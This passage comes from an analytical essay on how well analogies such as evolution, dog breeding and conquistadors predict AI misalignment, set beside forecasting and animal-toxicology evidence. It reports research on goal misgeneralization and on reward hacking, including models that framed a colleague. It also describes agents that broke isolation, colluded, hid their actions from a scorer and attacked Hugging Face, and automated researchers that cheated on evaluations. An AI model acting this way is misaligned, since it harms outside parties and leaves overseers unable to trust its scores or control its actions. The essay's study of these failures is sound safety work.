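The columns combine different things. For inventions, "control" means the chance that an invention transforms the world. For products, "extinction" means a serious defect, and the highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled. There is also at least one error, since the average of 30.5 per cent for present AI systems is below the lowest figure in its range.

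Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement. He gave the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the others. He invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights.

Judgements about what to include in each class matter at least as much. About half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly dominant species, the starting estimate is 50 per cent. But other great apes are also intelligent, and apparently none of them has wiped out another species. Averaging over eight great ape species gives 6.25 per cent, and averaging over 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent. The same extinctions therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of 450, depending on which animals are counted as intelligent.

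Something similar happens with inventions. None has yet caused human extinction, so he needed a formula that gives an answer above zero. He used a standard one that starts at 50 per cent and falls with each harmless case:

estimated chance of extinction = 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of past inventions that might have seemed threatening. Nine broad categories of invention give 5 per cent. Counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6 per cent.

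The method of averaging also makes a large difference. With two estimates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent, because the high estimate dominates. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 0.1 per cent. He applied it to odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the numbers are small. Over all the classes, the ordinary average chance of extinction within fifty years is about 4 per cent and the geometric mean is about 0.03 per cent.

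Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. His best answer is that people can at least see which classes they have to rely on to reach a high or low number. This improves on a bare list of analogies, because a reader who disagrees with him about great apes can change one number and see how the result changes. A reader of Barnett or Cotra has to guess what else the writer considered.

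Studying a whole class can also reveal differences within it. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. This comparison is more informative than either set of extinctions alone, because it suggests that a sudden arrival is more dangerous than a gradual one.

Extinction is unlikely in most of the classes. If we leave out the car recalls, only the megafauna class gives a probability well above 50 per cent. But the estimates vary widely, and the averages for newly dominant species and known threats differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

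He was most surprised that AI control of resources looked so much more likely than extinction. His classes also differ on this. In the class he trusted most, the two averages are nearly equal, at 6.0 and 6.7 per cent. The gap comes mainly from present AI systems, past inventions, and governments and companies. He made no estimate of extinction for governments and companies. He had considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples and minority languages, but decided that much of it was absorption into larger societies rather than extinction.

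The agreement that extinction is unlikely may be partly a selection effect. If an asteroid or an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so humanity has survived every past threat on any list that people compile. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats and thinks it matters less for recent man-made ones, which haven't had long to cause extinction. Still, only the class in which other species were the victims has a record of actual extinctions.

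## Ruling out rival explanations of the agreement

A source adds little support if someone picked it because it agrees, or if it was bound to agree. Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new source adds support when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier sources had not ruled out.

### Pollen and powdered stone

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown put pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* in water and saw the grains jiggling under his microscope. He ruled out currents and evaporation. He wondered whether the pollen's unusual size and shape was responsible, but pollen from other plants moved too. The cause might still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so he tried every mineral he could grind to powder, and even a fragment of the Sphinx. The particles still moved. Almost 80 years later Albert Einstein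 explained the motion by the movement of the water's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the long series of experiments in support.

Many of these experiments were not conditionally independent. If a drive in pollen caused the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move would make us expect the next kind to move too. Schupbach concludes that independence is the wrong test here. Two experiments can be almost identical, as long as the one difference between them can rule out a serious rival explanation.

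He gives five conditions for a successful step. The table applies them to Brown's minerals and to the generalisation that selecting on a measured outcome tends to produce aims that differ from that outcome.

| Condition | Brownian motion | Aims that differ from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Past detections.** Earlier sources gave the same result. | Several kinds of pollen moved. | Humans use contraception, and a dog may learn only not to steal while its owner is watching. |
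| **Success.** The favoured hypothesis and a rival both explain those results. | Moving molecules, or a drive in pollen. | A general effect of selection, or something that happens only in evolved creatures. |
| **Competition.** The results give us no reason to accept both. | Either cause would be enough to explain the motion. | The two contradict each other. |
| **Discrimination.** The favoured hypothesis strongly explains getting the result from a new source, and the rival strongly explains not getting it. | Powdered minerals. | An artificial system that learns from a score. |
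| **New detection.** The new source gives the result. | The powder moved. | This depends on experiments with AI. |

Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis *h* explains a result *e* like this:

explanatory power = (P(*h* if *e*) − P(*h* if not *e*)) ÷ (P(*h* if *e*) + P(*h* if not *e*))

The scale runs from −1 to 1. "Success" requires only that both hypotheses score above zero for the old results. "Discrimination" is much stricter, because it requires the favoured hypothesis to score close to 1 for the new result and the rival to score close to 1 for the absence of that result. The new result is then almost impossible if the rival is true, so observing it practically eliminates the rival.

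If the two hypotheses can't both be true, the favoured one then has this probability:

new probability ≈ *p* ÷ (*p* + *cq*)

Here *p* is the favoured hypothesis's probability before the new result, *c* is the combined probability of all explanations other than it and the rival, and *q* is how likely the result is if one of those others is true. Suppose the favoured hypothesis starts at 30 per cent, the rival at 50 and everything else at 20, and the other explanations also predict the result, so *q* is 1. Eliminating the rival raises the favoured hypothesis to 60 per cent. If the rival had started at 5 per cent and everything else at 65, the favoured hypothesis would have risen to just under 32. Ruling out an explanation that was already very unlikely therefore raises the favoured hypothesis's probability only slightly.

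Harris accepts this account for Brown's experiments, but not for most comparisons of models. The generalisation about aims is closer to Brown's case, because human evolution and dog training would be instances of it.

### Why a fifth animal doesn't help

Suppose a farmer selects hens for the number of eggs they lay and ends up with hens that mostly care about driving other hens off the nest. Adding this as a fifth analogy wouldn't help us tell whether the mismatch is a general effect of selection or specific to evolved creatures, because we'd expect the same result either way.

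An artificial system can test the claim that selection produces the wrong aim only in evolved creatures, because it has no ancestors that competed for food and mates. One such system with the wrong aim refutes that claim. But the claim that selection *tends* to produce the wrong aim allows exceptions, so one system with the right aim doesn't refute it.

Two other rival explanations are probably more serious. One is that the mismatch comes from careless training, which developers can correct. The other is that language models might misbehave because they imitate the people whose writing they learned from.

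### Games with a misplaced coin

The first clear demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play from the pixels on the screen. In one game, the network earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

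This network had no evolved drives and was not trained on human writing, so the result counts against both explanations. Langosco and colleagues compare the result to human evolution.

The result is much weaker evidence against the idea that careless training is the cause. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network went for the coin far more reliably. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the network kept relying on that location until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

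The researchers also designed these games so that a wrong aim would earn a perfect score in training. That was a sensible way to show that the problem exists, but it means we can't use the games to estimate how common the problem is. Whether an aim is wrong can also depend on what the researchers intended. In another maze, a network trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which is a mistake only if its makers cared about shape rather than colour.

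Later work suggests that the training method matters too. Standard training maximises average reward, so it can neglect rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with minimising the largest expected *regret*, the gap between a system's score in a situation and the best possible score there. The paper proves that this kind of mismatch can occur under the first objective but not under the second. In simple simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to it, though they didn't always reach the ideal solution. A more accurate generalisation would therefore specify which kinds of selection it covers.

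### Cheating on code tests

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. People often cite it as proof that training produces unintended aims, which it is in the sense that nobody intended the cheating. But a system that cheats to pass a test may be aiming at exactly what the test measures, as if evolution had made humans want as many descendants as possible. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI system might want the reward itself or one of several things close to it, and that the risks depend on which.

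An aim that the training never rewarded would be better evidence for the generalisation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for such an aim by building an open version of an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. They gave 103 programming problems to the language model Llama 3.3 70B, with incorrect tests that honest solutions would fail and hints about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

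The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Nothing in the training had rewarded framing anyone. On a combined scale of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, models from training runs where they learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that never learned to.

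However, the result changed when the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but in the other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same, so selection on the test score can't be the whole explanation. Jose and Stastny attribute the wider misbehaviour to an existing association between cheating and being misaligned. The model presumably picked that up from human writing, which is the explanation that the video games had ruled out for *their* networks. (Jose and Stastny also report that another team found no measurable benefit from such instructions.)

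Researchers tried to remove the association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as helpful. The model seemed persuaded and defended this view even in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated attitudes may therefore be a poor predictor of how later training will change it.

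*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the more general view that reward hacking results from training capable models on imperfect measures rather than from particular training choices. That may be true of the cheating itself, but the wider misbehaviour depends on at least one training choice, since changing the instructions largely prevented it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

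The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Most of those that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

So far this looks like reward hacking on a very large scale. It resembles Volkswagen's software more than human evolution, because the agents were pursuing a passing score itself, not something that had merely correlated with one in training. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes this as altruism towards peers and notes that agents often helped even when it did nothing for their own task.

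That looks more like an aim other than the agent's own score, but we can't tell where it came from. OpenAI's training might have rewarded cooperation, or the agents might have been imitating people who make sacrifices for a team. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Cotra thinks the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Greenblatt (2026) supports this milder reading in a summary with the same title as the report, saying that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Their attempts to disguise what they were doing were mostly aimed at the scorer. Still, a system that will break into another company's computers to pass a test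 is dangerous even if its only goal is to pass.

### Training the failures away

The best recent evidence on the other side is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten known problems in small language models, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents ran in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, spent about half an hour trying each one, and saw how it scored on three to five tests. The researchers hid another test from the agents.

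On that hidden test, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on all ten problems. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and general abilities remained mostly intact. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

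The problems shrank but didn't disappear. In two single runs on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the full team of agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. In a trial on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an automated researcher reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

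These results fit the analogy with dog breeding better than the one with natural selection. Developers who can measure a bad tendency can often reduce it, and the improvement extends beyond the tests they trained against. But Chen and colleagues also found that working on only one test didn't produce a general improvement, which is what we'd expect if selecting on a single measure tends to miss the intended aim. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, which could score higher by chance.

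The method also needs a test for the problem, and some problems don't have one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then believe they had made a system safe when they hadn't.

### What the analogies still add

We can now watch artificial systems go wrong, so another historical example adds almost no evidence that they can. An analogy is still useful if it rules out an explanation that the AI experiments leave open. For instance, aims might go astray only in systems too simple to understand what their makers wanted, and the network that ran past the coin had no such understanding. Humans are a counterexample, since biologists know what natural selection favoured and use contraception anyway. But the agents that attacked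 Hugging Face also understood that they were exceeding their task, so there is now some direct evidence from AI.

The analogies may be more useful for thinking about systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has seen an AI system outmatch a government, but Cortés and Pizarro did overthrow empires. Predictions about such systems based on today's models also assume, as the analogies do, that what is true of one case will be true of a different one.

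In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) show how wrong such a prediction could be. They rewarded 11 language models of different sizes for satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits or agreement with their politics. They then measured how much more the models exploited those users than the others. When the models acted as life coaches, this gap was smaller for larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap (on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was +0.81 when the models gave advice as general chatbots and +0.72 on political questions.

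Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that larger models are safer. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the trend reversed in models that were far from superhuman. Today's models are still a better analogy than conquistadors for most questions about training, because developers will probably train future systems in much the same way.

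### Observations that would divide the analogies

Cases where the analogies lead to different predictions may be more useful. One test would offer a trained system a choice between a high score and the things that usually came with a high score in training. Someone who relies on the evolution analogy should expect the system to choose those things, as people choose ice cream over descendants, while someone who relies on the corporation analogy should expect it to choose the score, as companies choose profit. The coin experiment fits the evolution analogy, and the Hugging Face agents mostly fit the corporation analogy. If more capable systems consistently chose the score, evolution would be the wrong guide to their aims, although they could still be dangerous.

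Another test is whether good behaviour survives later training. Developers could reduce a problem such as deception, train the system for a long time on unrelated tasks, and then measure deception again. Most of the improvement should last if breeding dogs is the right comparison, whereas the old tendency should come back if raising a chimpanzee is the right one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through extensive further training. Jose and Stastny mention one study in which the effects of early alignment training often didn't last, which is some evidence for the chimpanzee comparison.

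The third observation is whether agents keep using access they no longer need, like the conquistadors who stayed and ruled, or lose interest, like a dog that has stolen the sausage it wanted. At Hugging Face, the agents' activity fell sharply after a day or so, when they had learned little about the scorer. But many of their runs had also ended by then, so we can't tell whether they lost interest or were no longer running. To find out, researchers could repeat the situation in a sealed simulation, tell the agents that their scores are final, and leave them running.

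## How well multiple analogies have predicted outcomes elsewhere

Nobody can yet check a prediction about superhuman AI, but people also combine imperfect comparisons in fields where they later learn the outcome. Results from those fields give some idea of whether adding a second or third analogy improves predictions.

### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, such as a threatened nurses' strike and a country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and threw out the answers of experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 28 per cent of the time.

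In Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, each expert listed analogies to a conflict, noted how they resembled and differed from it, and rated their similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also marked which of the conflict's possible outcomes was closest to what had happened in each analogy. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and forecast the outcome marked for the analogy with the highest rating. One expert compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). Each analogy suggested a different outcome, and the forecast was the one marked for the bank takeover.

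| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts without the method | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – from experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| – from experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – from experts with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |
| – from experts who didn't meet both of those conditions | 72 | 39% |

Expertise alone did little to improve forecasts. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that undergraduates scored 29 per cent in a companion study.

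The rise from 32 to 46 per cent is encouraging but fragile. Most of it comes from two conflicts, the one about the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. In the other six, the average rises only from 31 to 36 per cent. The researchers also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and 44 of the 106 forecasts in the "without" group came from experts who had tried to think of analogies and failed. Somebody who decides to use the method can't know beforehand whether they will think of an analogy. If we count everyone who tried it, the accuracy is about 42 per cent.

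The 60 per cent figure combines the effect of having several analogies with that of direct experience, which seemed to help separately. Forecasts based on an expert's own experience or that of someone close to them were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for analogies from third-party accounts. The experts also chose how many analogies to list, and those who listed several may have worked harder or known more about that kind of dispute. Long experience doesn't seem to be the explanation, since specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. With only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably.

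The rule used only the closest analogy, except to break ties, so the extra analogies hardly ever helped by agreeing with one another. They probably helped by giving the expert more candidates, since someone who remembers three disputes is more likely to find a close match than someone who remembers one. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, accuracy was only 39 or 40 per cent.

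### A few familiar cases or a whole class

Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school curriculum in Israel with a small team. The members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the other projects when he gave his own estimate, but apparently hadn't used that knowledge.

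In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that private-equity investors' forecasts from a reference class did better than forecasts from a few analogies the investors already knew. In a second test, on film revenues, a method that combines a reference class with reasoning from particular cases did better than regression models.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment with a group at a private-equity company. The group first forecast the return on a current investment from the steps it would involve, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. It then compared the investment with categories of similar ones and found that its forecast was more than double their return. This shows that the group was unusually optimistic, but not that it was wrong, because the forecast was compared with the returns on other investments rather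 than with the actual return on this one. The article also mentions the head of a film studio who usually forecast a film's revenue from a single earlier film and had never used more than two.

A wider set helped the investors, whereas pooling reduced Green and Armstrong's accuracy. One possible reason is that their 210 analogies were the ones the experts happened to remember, while a proper reference class also includes cases nobody would think of, such as dull failures. Another is that a rate of return is a number, and errors in numbers partly cancel when averaged, but in a vote between "strike" and "no strike", several poor analogies can outnumber a good one.

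### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In June 1965 President Lyndon Johnson was close to deciding to raise American troop numbers in South Vietnam from 70,000 to over 200,000. Under Secretary of State George Ball sent his colleagues a warning in the last days of the month, according to the extract from the Pentagon Papers on the Famous Trials website.

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the historical comparisons behind the US decisions on Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders used these comparisons to work out what to do, not merely to justify a policy. If he is right, Vietnam is a case where leaders used analogies to make a real forecast.

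Two of the comparisons favoured intervention. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and faced a larger war a year later. In Korea, American-led forces had stopped a communist invasion of the South. According to reading notes on Khong's book, also called *Analogies at War*, these cases made it easy to see the Viet Cong as an invading force that the United States had to stop early.

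The Munich and Korea analogies both support intervention in Vietnam only if the war there was aggression from outside. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the conflict in Vietnam had indigenous roots. If so, both analogies failed for the same reason. An official who saw every communist war as an invasion would have found both relevant whatever was happening in Vietnam, so the second added little to the first, even though the two events were on different continents and more than a decade apart. That outlook wasn't foolish, since it had fitted Korea quite well.

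The officials also had an analogy that suggested the opposite. In 1954 the French lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and withdrew from Vietnam. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), a memorandum written for the President and dated 30 June, assessed whether the comparison was useful by listing differences between the two cases. France, for instance, had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule against a communist-led revolution for national independence.

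That difference is real, but its importance depends on why the French lost. The Americans could hope to do better if people fought the French because France wanted a colony, but the difference hardly mattered if people would have fought any foreign army. Anyone who examined the Korea analogy as closely would have found the difference in who was directing the war. People in debates about AI also tend to examine unwelcome analogies more strictly than welcome ones. In 22 cases, some of Green and Armstrong's experts predicted something that none of their own analogies supported. They were right 25 per cent of the time, but following the fixed rule would have made them right 45 per cent of the time.

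Vietnam is only one case, though, and everyone who now calls the French war the better analogy knows how the American war ended. If South Vietnam had survived, historians might be praising the officials who relied on the Munich analogy.

### Rats, dogs and patients

Drug companies have a much larger record. They test new drugs on animals, usually including a rodent such as a rat and a non-rodent such as a dog. Each animal is a flawed analogy for a patient. If a drug goes on to human trials, the companies learn how it affects people.

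In *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000) collected 221 harmful effects in people of 150 compounds from 12 companies. Each effect was serious enough to end a drug's development or restrict its use, for example by limiting the dose. The companies then checked whether the drug had harmed the same organ system in animals.

| Where the same organ system was affected | Share of human toxicities |
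|---|---|
| Rodents and non-rodents | 36% |
| Non-rodents only | 27% |
| Rodents only | 7% |
| Neither | 30% |

Tests in non-rodents therefore predicted 63 per cent of the toxicities, tests in rodents predicted 43 per cent, and at least one of the two predicted 70 per cent (the abstract gives 71). Adding rodent tests to non-rodent tests caught only another 7 per cent of the toxicities.

Rodents and non-rodents, like climate models, have some of their errors in common. If they had missed toxicities independently, they would both have missed about 21 per cent (0.37 × 0.57) instead of 30. Neither kind of animal anticipated 14 of 31 liver toxicities, when independence would predict about 11, so the overlap isn't only due to some organs being harder to study than others. Some shared failures have an obvious cause. For example, neither a rat nor a dog can report a headache.

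The 36 per cent is the chance that both kinds of animal reacted badly to a drug, given that it harmed people, not the chance that a drug harms people when both kinds of animal react badly. Olson and colleagues collected only drugs that had harmed people, so we can't tell from their data how often animals react badly to drugs that are safe for us. Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, insist that no test counts as predictive without that information. They set the standard very high, but they are right that catching most of the harm isn't enough, because a useless test that came out positive for every drug would have anticipated all 221 toxicities.

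This can make a large difference. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such studies, describes one in which 73 per cent of the drug ingredients that cause cancer in people tested positive in rodents. That is about as good as the overall figure from Olson and colleagues. But only 20 per cent of the ingredients that tested positive in rodents caused cancer in people. These figures and the number of positive tests (161 out of 287) imply that about half of the ingredients that don't cause cancer in people also tested positive, so the likelihood ratio of a positive test is only about 1.4.

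The most direct evidence on agreement comes from a much older study. Olson and colleagues report that in 1962 J. T. Litchfield compared the effects of six drugs on rats, dogs and people. Toxic effects that appeared only in rats rarely occurred in people, and those that appeared only in dogs occurred in people slightly more often. About 70 per cent of the effects that appeared in both animals also occurred in people. So agreement between two flawed sources can be much stronger evidence than a result from only one of them, at least for these six drugs, which all came from one company.

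Later researchers also counted false alarms. *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry* (2017) covers 182 molecules. When animals showed a toxic effect, people did too in 43 per cent of cases, and when animals showed none, people showed none in 86 per cent. *Six decades of evidence* adds that the animal tests detected 48 per cent of the human toxicities and were correctly negative in 84 per cent of the cases without one. A toxic effect in animals therefore has a likelihood ratio of 48 ÷ 16, or 3.

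The study's figures also imply that about 80 per cent of the possible toxicities didn't occur in people anyway, so a clean result in animals raises the chance that a given toxicity won't occur in people only from about 80 to 86 per cent. According to the National Academies' *Advancing Disease Modeling in Animal-Based Research in Support of Precision Medicine* (2018), one workshop speaker cited this study as evidence that a lack of toxicity in several species is a good sign, but these numbers suggest it is only a modest one.

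Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, have since calculated likelihood ratios from data on 7,565 drugs. They compare each species with humans but don't compare the species with one another, so their ratios for single species don't show how much more predictive a finding is when several species agree. If a company abandons a drug because it poisoned dogs, nobody finds out whether it would have poisoned people, and a larger database can't fill that gap.

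### What carries over to AI

Toxicologists can give a ratio of 3 because they know what happened to people who took the drugs. No such record exists for the evolution analogy. A catalogue of historical disasters doesn't provide one because, like Olson and colleagues' data, it leaves out the harmless cases.

Green and Armstrong's procedure is easier to adopt. Anyone can list several analogies, write down the differences and rate the similarity of each before drawing a conclusion. Their results also suggest giving the closest analogy far more weight than the others. For most questions about training, the closest analogy is today's AI systems, which researchers have experienced directly, unlike the conquest of Mexico. But even with a good procedure, experts were wrong more often than right about fairly ordinary disputes.

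Reference classes will be harder to find for AI. strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* quotes an author who accepts that precedents are hard to find for new technologies, but adds that most projects don't involve new technology. McKinsey Quarterly is more optimistic, and gives the example of EMI, a music company that brought out a new kind of medical scanner in the 1970s and lost the market to firms that already knew how to sell such equipment. Studying other companies that had entered unfamiliar markets would have helped EMI predict sales, but not whether the scanner would work. Past technologies may likewise help us predict how quickly businesses adopt AI, but still be a poor guide to what a superhuman system would do.

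The forum post *The Outside View's Domain* begins with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that life must come from death as death comes from life, because waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. People have woken up every morning for as long as there have been people, but even such a long track record doesn't help, because the question is whether death is like sleep.

AI researchers could at least test the analogies fairly on present systems. Before publishing an experiment, they could send a description of it to people who favour different analogies, ask each to predict the result, and keep score. After a few dozen experiments, they would know whether people who reason from dog breeding predict better than people who reason from evolution, and whether a prediction is more reliable when the two groups agree. If an analogy led to poor predictions about today's models, there would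 be little reason to trust it for those or for superhuman models. One that led to good predictions might still fail for superhuman models.
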